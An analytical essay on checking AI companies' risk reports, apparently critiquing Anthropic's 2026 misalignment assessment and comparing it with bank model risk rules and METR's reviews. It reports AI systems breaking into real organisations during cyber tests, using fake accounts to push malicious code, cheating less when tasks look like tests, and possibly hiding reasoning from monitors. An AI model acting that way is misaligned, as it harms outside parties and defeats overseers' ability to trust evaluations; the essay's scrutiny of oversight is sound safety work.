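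The 85% threshold is a judgement, unlike the measured score of 62.8%. If a system scoring 60% could replace the staff, the same 62.8% would support the opposite conclusion. The score also depends on the choice of problems. Anthropic left out those that an earlier system, Claude Mythos Preview, could solve reliably, so Model 2 would presumably score higher on the full set.

Even with a perfect answer about replacing staff, Anthropic would still need to work out how much faster AI would advance and what damage that would do before it could estimate harm. Its staff have not agreed on how likely those later steps are.

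### Anthropic's assessment of misalignment

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more ambitious because it traces the risk all the way to catastrophic harm. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 as of 15 July 2026. The worry is that a system with extensive access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's work or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely.

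Anthropic counts a computation inside a system as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, though honest mistakes do not count. The person might object because the computation is unethical, illegal or contrary to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave.

Anthropic considers eight ways an AI system could cause harm. The system could hold back effort across safety research or undermine particular pieces of that research. It could plant flaws in code for later systems to exploit, or corrupt later systems' training data. It could escape and operate outside the company, or run inside the company without authorisation. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

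It then defines the risk as the total expected harm that nobody prevents, and divides it into three parts:

Total harm = natural misalignment through the eight pathways + natural misalignment through any other route + deliberately engineered misalignment

"Natural" means that no person or AI system caused the misalignment on purpose. Most of the analysis concerns the first part, which Anthropic calls covered risk. It divides this again according to whether the misalignment is known, meaning that the company has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the expected harm is a product:

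Harm = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

These equations are true by definition, so any error must be in the values Anthropic puts into them. Anthropic states these values in words and argues for them in five of its eight numbered claims.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share that nobody prevents |
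|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

The second row has no estimate of harm. The product can still be small if the chance is small enough, but the result then depends mostly on Claim 3. If pervasive misalignment turned out to be merely unlikely, Anthropic could fall back only on its modest estimate of how much harm it could prevent.

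Claim 2 depends on how thoroughly the company has examined the misbehaviour it knows about. Anthropic judged that its systems had misbehaved mainly while trying to complete their assigned tasks, which it found worrying but not catastrophic. Ten days before the risk report came out, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, described an incident involving Mythos 5. AISI had asked the system to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had deliberately left it connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of those runs when it published the risk report, so its claim about known misalignment left out one of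 the most informative cases.

Claim 4 covers "context-dependent" misalignment, the kind that tests are least likely to find. As thezvi points out, the context could be the system's confidence that it is not in a test. Such a system could misbehave for most of its working life and still count as context-dependent, so the label makes the danger sound smaller than it could be. Anthropic is less confident in Claim 4 than in Claim 3, and thezvi thinks Claim 4 is probably true but finds the argument for it weak, because it rests mostly on the company's experience so far.

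Claim 7 is that the risk from routes outside the eight pathways is low, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is also low. For Claim 8, Anthropic argues that planting such a flaw without detection would be difficult and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. The argument about motive is incomplete because, as thezvi notes, someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and get much worse results than they intended.

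### What depends on Claim 1

Claim 1 is that Anthropic's systems are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company uses to evaluate and restrain them. It affects more terms in the equations than any other claim, although it does not supply a value for any of them. Anthropic bases the claim on tests in which its systems were poor at concealing their reasoning and disguising their actions. It had relied on a similar premise in April 2026, when it judged that Mythos Preview was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence about the model.

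The premise matters because much of the evidence is that Anthropic has not seen signs of a problem. The case for Claim 2 includes the fact that it has found no sign of hidden misalignment. Under Claim 3, Anthropic argues that it would have noticed pervasive misalignment in earlier systems, and that its assessment of the current ones would probably have revealed it. The case for Claim 4 uses weaker versions of the same arguments. Under Claim 5, Anthropic expects to catch a system that repeatedly attempts something harmful, and under Claim 6 it expects to have some chance of limiting the damage from misalignment that its tests missed. If a system could hide what it was doing, the lack of observed problems would support these claims much less. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

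An example with invented figures shows why a shared premise matters so much. Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that a system is pervasively misaligned. If it is misaligned and bad at hiding it, testers have a 95% chance of seeing signs. If they see none, the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.6%. Suppose also that safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm.

Now suppose the system is good at hiding, so testers would have only a 20% chance of seeing signs of misalignment. The same clean test would then leave an 8% chance that the system is misaligned. Safeguards would also fail to prevent 80% of the harm. Together, the higher chance of misalignment and the weaker safeguards multiply the expected harm by about 120.

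If there is a 10% chance that the system is good at hiding, the expected harm is about 13 times the original figure. An analyst who treated the errors in the two estimates as independent, each with a 10% chance, would get only four times the original figure. Each probability would be right, but the total would be too low by a factor of about three because both errors have the same cause.

Anthropic's case for Claim 3 has the same problem. Anthropic gives four arguments that unknown pervasive misalignment is improbable. It concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely" based on earlier systems and on its assessment of the current systems' behaviour, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments in deliberately training systems to misbehave and on the particular training the current systems received. From all four together, it concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely". That is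 reasonable to the extent that the arguments would fail for different reasons, but at least the two based on earlier systems and current behaviour both depend on Claim 1.

The evidence for Claim 1 comes mostly from tests, and a system with strong covert capabilities might be able to recognise those tests and perform badly on purpose. Even so, thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now.

Claim 1 could also be true and still not be enough. In July 2026, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told Claude that the tests were simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. It discovered this only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity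 incidents* (2026), even that review missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic missed the incidents because of where it looked, and would have missed them even if the system could not conceal anything.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search. But it came after the risk report, and it relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour, which assumes some of what the company wanted to establish.

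### Is the list of threats complete?

Claim 7 is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. This is harder to support than the other claims because it concerns scenarios that nobody has described. Some of Anthropic's categories cover every case by definition. For example, misalignment must be either known or unknown. But the eight pathways are only the possibilities that Anthropic's staff thought of and considered most important. Anthropic's main argument that they suffice is that its staff thought about the matter carefully.

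*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the company's first attempt, a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 that took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine "representative" pathways. The change from nine to eight may mean nothing, since analysts can merge two pathways or split one. The word "representative" matters more, because if safeguards work against a representative sample of threats, that is some reason to expect them to work against the rest.

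But thezvi objects that Anthropic's eight pathways cannot serve as a sample in this way, because the company designed its defences with them in mind. Success against those eight is therefore weaker evidence that the defences would work against other pathways.

The overlap between two independently made lists gives a rough estimate of how many items both have missed. Biologists count fish this way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many fish in the next catch carry a mark. Suppose Anthropic lists eight pathways, an outside team lists eight without seeing Anthropic's, and six appear on both lists. The estimated total is 8 × 8 ÷ 6, or about 11. The teams have found ten between them, so about one is missing. If only four appeared on both lists, the teams would have found 12 of an estimated 16, and about four would be missing. The estimate would probably be too low, since two teams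 of AI researchers are likely to overlook the same pathways. It would still give outsiders more to check than the company's assurance that it thought carefully.

*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warns that misalignment could spread while people are using a system, for instance through memory that persists from one task to the next. Testing a fresh copy before release would not detect this. Redwood found that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos was the only company risk report to discuss the possibility explicitly.

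A definition can also exclude a scenario from the risk model. Anthropic leaves honest mistakes out of its misalignment section, so a system that caused a disaster through carelessness would not count. To thezvi, this looks like a serious omission after the failures at OpenAI that ended in the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI systems. Much of the damage from those failures was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. Anthropic can reasonably treat carelessness as a separate problem, but then its low rating for misalignment does not cover carelessness.

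### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic names four limitations of its assessment. Its systems might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as systems grow larger. They might recognise tests more often than it believes. And some forms of context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

The first of these directly casts doubt on Claim 1. The second undermines any inference from earlier systems to later ones, and the third and fourth bear on Claims 3 and 4. None of the four is about a missing pathway, although Claim 7 has some of the weakest support of the eight claims.

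A company can also list a limitation without deciding what to do about it. According to thezvi, Anthropic several times concedes a version of an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. Anthropic did make one general allowance for uncertainty by rating the overall risk "low" when its claims alone pointed to "very low". Outsiders have had little chance to judge whether that was enough. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR using only the company's internal version of the report.

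### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind argue

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have relied more heavily on what their systems cannot do. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rested on the system's lack of stealth and situational awareness. Touzet and colleagues found that both companies' risk estimates, and Anthropic's at the time, went no further than capability scores.

An argument that a system lacks a dangerous ability is short, and critics can quickly find the premise to challenge, as the outside reviewers of the Gemini case did. It also fails as soon as the system gains that ability. Bowman concluded from the 2025 pilot that the familiar approach of relying separately on capability, alignment and control was inadequate for current systems, which could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them.

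Anthropic's August argument therefore combines claims about what its systems can do, what they tend to do and what its safeguards would catch. This combination would make the argument stronger if the claims were independent. But Claim 1 is a claim about inability, so the newer argument could fail in much the same way as Google DeepMind's, and the failure would be harder to spot among so many other claims.

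### Six points of failure

A company can make mistakes in choosing scenarios (point 1 below), gathering evidence (points 2 and 3) or turning the evidence into an estimate (points 4 to 6).

1. Missing scenarios. These can be quite ordinary. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 overlooked the platforms on which paid contractors give feedback on its systems' answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had left its filters against biological weapons off there for eleven months. It later corrected the February rating. Nobody needed to imagine a new kind of threat to avoid this error. A full list of the places where people were using the systems would have been enough.

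2. Unrepresentative tests. A test can be accurate about the wrong thing. Before Anthropic lets its staff use a new system widely, it carries out a short review, and most or all of the evidence for that review comes from earlier snapshots of the system, taken before training had finished. If the last stage of training changed the system's behaviour, the review could miss it. Tests can also become less informative over time. A company that knows what its assessment measures may end up training systems to do well on it without meaning to. Anthropic argues that this has not happened to a worrying extent, but Claude raised the concern when the company asked it to review the report.

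3. Systems that recognise tests. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive system they tested, but they disagree about why newer ones behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The candidate explanations are that training has improved and that the newer systems realise when someone is evaluating them. Both explanations fit the good test results, but only the first gives a reason to expect good behaviour in ordinary use. An Anthropic experiment shows that the second is possible. Researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. It then cheated significantly less on programming tasks when they presented the tasks as a test for cheating. Before that training, the same change in presentation had made no significant difference. This was an artificial case, so it doesn't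 tell us how common the effect is in systems that the company releases.

4. Uncalibrated expert judgement. Experts are well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about nine times in ten. Analysts can check this by first asking them questions with known answers, but no such record exists for predictions about AI catastrophes. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of its entry-level researchers. Its systems had already outgrown most of the relevant tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, up to about 17% of a larger staff could plausibly have disagreed. A bigger survey would fix that problem, but it would not help if the whole staff shared the same misjudgement. For its August report, Anthropic's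 estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from a single interviewee.

5. Hidden dependence. Claim 1 is one example, and the argument for Claim 5 contains another. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned system would probably need several attempts to do serious harm, and that its monitors would probably catch at least one. Suppose that they catch 30% of attempts. If every attempt is a fresh chance, they will catch at least one in ten with 97% probability. But if the monitors always notice some kinds of behaviour and never notice others, and all ten attempts are of the same kind, the probability is still 30%. There is a further difficulty with what happens after detection. Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misalignment, so thezvi doubts that the signs of a more dangerous kind would stand out.

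6. Verbal ratings without numbers. Anthropic multiplies and adds quantities that it describes only in words, and thezvi notes that it does not strictly define "very low", "low" and "medium". Words do allow some checks. A total cannot be smaller than any of its parts, so once Anthropic had rated the risk from engineered misalignment "low", it could not consistently have called the overall risk "very low". They don't allow much more than that. Suppose that an argument multiplies three chances and its writer calls each of them "unlikely". A reader who takes the word to mean 5% will get a total of about one in 8,000, and a reader who takes it to mean 30% will get about one in 37.

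## What banking rules mean by model risk

US banking rules cover only methods that produce numbers, so a rating such as "very low" would not count as the output of a model. British and Canadian regulators define models differently. A firm checks only what its definition covers, so anyone who wants AI companies to adopt model risk management has to choose a definition first.

### Wrong models and misused models

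SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs.

A model may be wrong for its purpose, like a forecast of mortgage defaults based only on years of rising house prices. People may also misunderstand the output of a sound model. For example, a manager might take a correctly calculated value-at-risk to be the most the bank could lose in a day, and the bank may then run short of cash when losses exceed it.

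Misuse is easy to overlook in AI safety. Ord and colleagues' formula allows for the chance that an argument is flawed, but a company can also apply a sound argument to the wrong decision. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched allows for one year of improvements in prompting and tools. A developer that still relied on it in the third year would be misusing an argument that may have been sound at the start.

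The Federal Reserve wrote its guidance on model risk jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two regulators assumed that every model is somewhat inaccurate, because models simplify reality. They asked banks to understand the error and allow for it, and expected the risk to grow with a model's complexity, uncertainty about its inputs, how widely a bank uses it and the damage it could do. Earlier US guidance had concentrated on validation, but OCC (2011) wanted banks to manage model risk like any other risk, by identifying its sources, assessing its size and controlling it.

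### The narrower definition of 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. A model now has to be a *complex* quantitative method. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic like that in spreadsheets, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. When a bank multiplies its mortgage balance by a default rate and a loss rate to set its reserve, the multiplication is not a model under SR 26-2, but the statistical method that produced the default rate probably is.

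The agencies also narrowed the kind of harm that counts. In 2011 model risk meant the potential for "adverse consequences", and the examples included poor strategic decisions and damage to a bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now refer to "adverse financial consequences". If an AI company underestimated the risk that its system would help someone build a biological weapon, the new wording, read literally, would count the deaths only so far as they cost the company money. The 2011 wording is a better starting point for AI companies, although its examples were also harms to the bank itself.

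SR 26-2 has four terms for judging how much risk a model carries. *Inherent risk* depends on the model's assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and any limits in the data. *Exposure* is how much the bank's business decisions depend on the model's output, measured, for example, by the size of the portfolio. *Purpose* is what the bank uses the model for. The agencies generally regard a model as riskier if it helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. Exposure and purpose together make up *materiality*.

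Suppose a bank uses the same method to set reserves for $1 billion of mortgages and to choose which customers receive a brochure. The inherent risk is the same in both uses, but the materiality is far greater in the first. The agencies give no formula for combining inherent risk and materiality, so the bank has to use judgement. If it decides that the brochure model is immaterial, it may do no more than keep the model on a list, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

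Anthropic's assessment of misalignment would rank high on inherent risk, because it combines many assumptions with little data. Its purpose would also rank high, because the company uses the assessment to justify carrying on. Exposure is harder to apply to AI, because a bank can count the dollars that depend on a model, while an AI company would have to count something like the people a wrong answer could harm.

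Under both the old and the new guidance, banks should consider model risk in aggregate as well as model by model. Aggregate risk comes from dependencies between models, such as shared assumptions, data and methods. For example, a bank might use one forecast of house prices to decide whom to lend to, how much to set aside for losses and what its mortgage securities are worth. If the forecast is too optimistic, the bank lends too much, reserves too little and overvalues its securities at the same time. Claim 1 in Anthropic's assessment, about covert capabilities, has a similar role to the house-price forecast.

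The agencies wrote about aggregate risk from the models within one bank. If three AI companies relied on the same flawed test, each could carefully examine its own aggregate risk and still miss the danger that all three were wrong at the same time.

### Scope, force and independence

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into quantitative estimates | Only complex ones, without simple arithmetic or rule-based software |
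| What harm counts | Adverse consequences | Adverse financial consequences |
| Which banks | All that the agencies supervise, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Force | Guidance that sets out "supervisory expectations" | No enforceable standards, and no supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
| Independence | Validators generally have no part in building or using the model and no stake in the result | The rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |
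| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

SR 11-7 had no asset threshold, as the consultancy Management Solutions notes in its comparison of the two texts. The OCC had already begun to loosen that guidance for small banks in 2025, when it clarified that they did not have to validate their models every year. SR 26-2 may still be relevant to a bank below the new threshold if it uses many complex models or does unusual business. An AI regulator would probably need to rely more on that exception, since a company's assets are a poor guide to how dangerous its system is.

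Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 is a law, so they differ less in force than they first appear to. But Risk.net, a trade publication, could describe SR 11-7 as having "required" banks to validate their models, and that word would not fit SR 26-2. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will bring no criticism, which is slightly more cautious than the wording of the guidance itself. A footnote in SR 26-2 explains this caution by noting that the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

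An examiner could not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance by keeping no list of its models, but could act if that failure contributed to unsafe lending. *Model Risk Management* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, interprets the guidance the same way. This arrangement is more tolerable in banking than it would be for catastrophic AI risks, where the first clear evidence of an unsafe practice might be the catastrophe.

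The agencies also removed much supporting detail. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, withdrew the OCC's handbook for examiners on model risk management, along with older guidance on credit scoring and on models for detecting money laundering.

The new wording on independence is mostly a change of emphasis. SR 11-7 already allowed the people who built a model to do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed their work critically. SR 26-2 still calls for enough independence to keep a reviewer objective, and warns about conflicts of interest between the staff who develop models and those who validate them. But a bank can now argue more easily that a careful review by a close colleague is good enough. AI companies that have their own staff review their risk reports would find the new wording easier to meet than the old.

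### Generative AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (which takes actions as well as producing text). The agencies' stated reason is that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as a system that only estimates a borrower's chance of default. Banks are supposed to use their general risk management practices to work out suitable controls for the excluded tools. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have a duty to deal with the risks, even without specific guidance.

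In April the agencies said they would issue a request for information, a public call for comments, "in the near future". It would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular. The OCC repeated the plan in May, according to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026). The request was still being planned on 9 July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). It does not appear to have come out by early December.

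The OCC did act by itself on 4 November, when it gave its examiners a framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), for judging how banks use generative and agentic AI. The OCC took the term from a recent executive order and applies it to AI in general, including the tools that banks already have. The title is therefore misleading for readers who know the term from AI safety, where superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

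The OCC wants examiners to look at what could go wrong, how much control the bank has handed over and how closely people supervise the AI, rather than how sophisticated the technology is. It says, for example, that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced system that only helps staff with drafts. SR 26-2 would exclude the payment agent both as rule-based software and as agentic AI.

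Even so, the framework does not fill the gap. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that it sets no expectations for banks. The framework treats some principles of model risk management only as possibly "instructive". The OCC also does not ask banks to add up their AI risks, although SR 26-2 treats aggregate risk as part of sound practice for ordinary models.

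The exclusion has limited bearing on AI safety cases because it concerns AI systems that banks use, whereas a safety case is an argument about an AI system. A safety case falls outside SR 26-2 because it is not a quantitative method, and this would remain true even if the agencies stopped excluding generative AI. The exclusion does matter when an AI company uses AI to gather its evidence, as Anthropic did when it had Claude review transcripts for signs of serious incidents.

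### Britain and Canada

The British equivalent is *SS1/23*, a statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The PRA published it on 17 May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to British banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

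SS1/23 therefore covers a limited set of firms, but its definition of a model is broader than either American one. SR 11-7 allowed inputs to be qualitative, including expert judgement, as long as the output was a number. SR 26-2 omits the sentence that said this, although the agencies still discuss models that rely heavily on expert judgement. The PRA allows both inputs and outputs to be qualitative. A statistical method that sorts borrowers into "low", "medium" and "high" risk is therefore clearly a model in Britain, even if its output contains no numbers.

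The method itself still has to be quantitative. The PRA was also less willing than the US agencies to dismiss rule-based software. In its 2022 consultation, *Model risk management principles for banks*, it warned that such software was becoming so much more complex that a firm would normally want someone to challenge its use in important decisions.

Canada has gone furthest in broadening the definition of a model. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, released its new *Guideline E-23* in September 2025, seven months before the US agencies narrowed their own definition. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. The previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, but the new one covers any model that "processes input data to generate results", according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall in *New guidance for AI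 models financial sector take effect May 2027*. OSFI names AI explicitly and does not exclude generative AI for being new.

E-23 applies to all models at the financial institutions that OSFI regulates, though OSFI reconsidered an earlier proposal to include pension plans. Some of those it consulted complained that its definition of a model was too broad. OSFI replied that the definition was "intentionally broad".

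### Is a safety case a model?

None of these regulators had AI safety cases in mind, so the answers below are readings of their definitions and not rulings.

| Case | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 | SS1/23 | E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simulation of ransomware damage based on experts' estimates | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| A count of employees' answers to a survey | No | No | No | Arguably |
| A verbal rating based on a written argument | No | No | Doubtful | Arguably |
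| A whole safety case | No | No | Doubtful | Arguably |
| Claude's review of transcripts | Disputed | No | Probably | Yes |

Whether expert opinion counts as a model depends on what an analyst does with it. The ransomware simulation turns experts' estimates into a dollar figure, so it meets the definition in SR 11-7, and probably the one in SR 26-2 if it is complex enough. For its survey of 16 employees about automating research, Anthropic needed only to read and count the answers, which no regulator would call a model, except perhaps Canada's. Yet Anthropic relied mainly on those answers for an important decision.

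A verbal rating is a harder case in Britain. The PRA accepts words as an output, and Anthropic's assessment contains equations, but Anthropic put words into those equations too, so no quantitative method produced the rating. Whether E-23 covers such a rating depends on how broadly a supervisor reads the word "processing". In a client advisory, Deeth Williams Wall (2026) list three components of a model: one takes in data and assumptions, one identifies relationships between the inputs, and one presents the results in a useful form. The evidence, reasoning and rating in a risk report match these fairly well. But a supervisor could reasonably object that OSFI meant a repeatable method, not an argument that people write afresh each time.

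Parts of a safety case may count as models even where the whole does not. Under SR 11-7, Barrett and colleagues' calculation of confidence in an emergency shutdown could count, because it applies probability theory to expert judgement and produces a number. It may not count under SR 26-2, because it multiplies three percentages, which looks like simple arithmetic. The agencies have also dropped "mathematical" from the kinds of theory that a model can apply.

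For an AI company, SR 26-2 would exclude a safety case's written argument and much of the AI-gathered evidence behind it. It might cover some forecasts and simulations, which AI risk reports mostly lack.

### Whether to stretch the term

AI risk assessments would need a definition close to the Canadian one, because the most important steps in current risk reports are matters of judgement. The British definition allows a conclusion expressed in words but still requires a quantitative method.

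One reason to stretch the term is that a company can make most of the errors described in the previous section without calculating anything. A definition limited to numbers would also encourage companies to be vague. Suppose two companies make the same argument, but one concludes that the risk is "very low" and the other estimates it at 0.1%. If only the second company's reasoning had to go through the checks that banks apply to models, it could easily avoid them by deleting the number.

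Whether a bank validates an AI tool can depend on whether it classifies the tool as a model. While SR 11-7 was still in force, most banks avoided validating Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, by classifying it and similar tools as productivity tools, according to the Risk.net article *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* They did this to introduce the tools quickly. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated such tools by default. Krishan Kumar Sharma, who works on model risk at Citi, wants banks to classify generative AI formally as a model and validate it before use. He bases this on testing but has kept the results confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much the validation achieved.

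The main argument against calling a safety case a model is that some model risk management tools need numbers. A bank can compare its forecast of defaults with the defaults that follow, but no single outcome would show that "very low" was the wrong rating. One head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net that "you cannot validate a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose system such as the one behind Copilot. Sharma agrees that traditional validation is difficult for these systems and cannot be as thorough as for ordinary models. The label might therefore lead readers to assume that someone has tested a safety case in ways that are not possible.

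A broad definition can also spread attention too thinly. A 186-page risk report contains many judgements, and a company that treated each one as a separate model could spend its time on paperwork and miss the most important premise. Safety engineers already have methods for written arguments, such as the search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0, and may see little need for a banking term.

These objections are good ones against the label "model", but weaker against the checks. The Federal Reserve dealt with the same difficulty in a footnote to SR 11-7. It excluded qualitative approaches from its definition of a model but added that banks should still subject them to "a rigorous control process". An AI company could likewise reserve the word "model" for its calculations and still apply rigorous controls to the qualitative parts of its safety case. The footnote does not explain what such a process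 should include, so someone would have to write those rules for safety cases.

The OCC's recent framework suggests that model risk checks should be triggered by the consequences of being wrong rather than by the technique used. For AI companies, the checks could apply to any reasoning, with or without numbers, that a company relies on to conclude that the risk from training or releasing a system is acceptable. Those consequences would have to include harm to people outside the company. A survey of 16 employees would then need scrutiny whenever a release depended on it, but a sophisticated simulation could wait if nobody used it for a decision.

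## Independent validation

A bank's main defence against a wrong model is validation, in which people who did not build the model check its reasoning, its results and whether it remains fit for use. Validators generally finish before the bank first uses the model. If the bank has an urgent reason to start sooner, the Federal Reserve advises it to tell users about the model's limitations, and to restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely until validation is finished.

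The nearest equivalent in AI is the five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments that METR has published since October 2025. In all five, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low but objected to part of Anthropic's case. Each review came after Anthropic had started using the systems.

US guidance divides validation into three parts. Validators examine whether the model's design makes sense (conceptual soundness), compare its outputs with what later happened (outcomes analysis), and keep checking that it works as conditions change (ongoing monitoring).

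### Conceptual soundness

Suppose a bank's statisticians have used ten years of data to build a model that predicts 2% of mortgages will default each year. A validator reads their documentation and asks why they chose those years, why they left out local unemployment, and which choices were matters of judgement. She then refits the model with data from a housing slump and gets 5%. The 2% forecast may still be right, but the bank now knows how much it depends on the choice of years.

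Most of this also applies to a written argument. A validator can list the claims in a risk report, ask what evidence supports each one, look for missing steps, and identify which claims the conclusion needs.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was roughly an independent validation of Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR rated each major claim on whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. METR also graded each problem by whether it could change the report's overall conclusion, and found none that could.

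Anthropic had counted Opus 4's susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a system into ignoring its rules) as a sign of limited ability, but METR thought this was barely evidence, since how easily someone can trick a system has little to do with how capable it is. METR disagreed most with the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. It pointed out that a system might have misaligned goals without spelling them out in its written reasoning. It considered this unlikely for Opus 4, based on experience with earlier systems and Opus 4's limited abilities, so METR's confidence in the conclusion fell only slightly.

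The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and Anthropic fixed many of them before publication. The final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, but the counts are not strictly comparable because some of the later issues were new.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It had doubts about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning its chance of detecting any misalignment present. Opus 4.6 might have recognised the tests, and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of, so it might have missed other problems too.

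### The staff survey

The third review, in May 2026, is the clearest example of a validator accepting a conclusion but rejecting the argument for it. Anthropic had concluded that there was a "very low" risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic system, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was the survey of 16 employees. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR examined the questions Anthropic asked as well as the answers it reported.

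The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40% or 0.1%. Anthropic's argument relied on the system being unable to do the job, and the survey could not show that this was anywhere near certain. Anthropic could instead have argued that a catastrophe would be improbable even if the system could do the job. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

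Five of the 16 at first chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them by direct message, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the system on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with the 11 who had given reassuring answers. If two people in each group had misread the question, the follow-up would have corrected only the two whose answers suggested a higher risk. METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

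Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review, but removed it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. One answer in 16 changes the evidence very little, but without it Anthropic could not accurately write "none", and readers of the risk report had no way to discover the mistake.

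The wording of the survey may also have encouraged low answers. The introduction told employees that their responses would be a main input in deciding whether the system had reached ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's framework that calls for stronger safeguards. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these problems minor and was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had cut their working time by 20%, but the tools had lengthened it by 19%.

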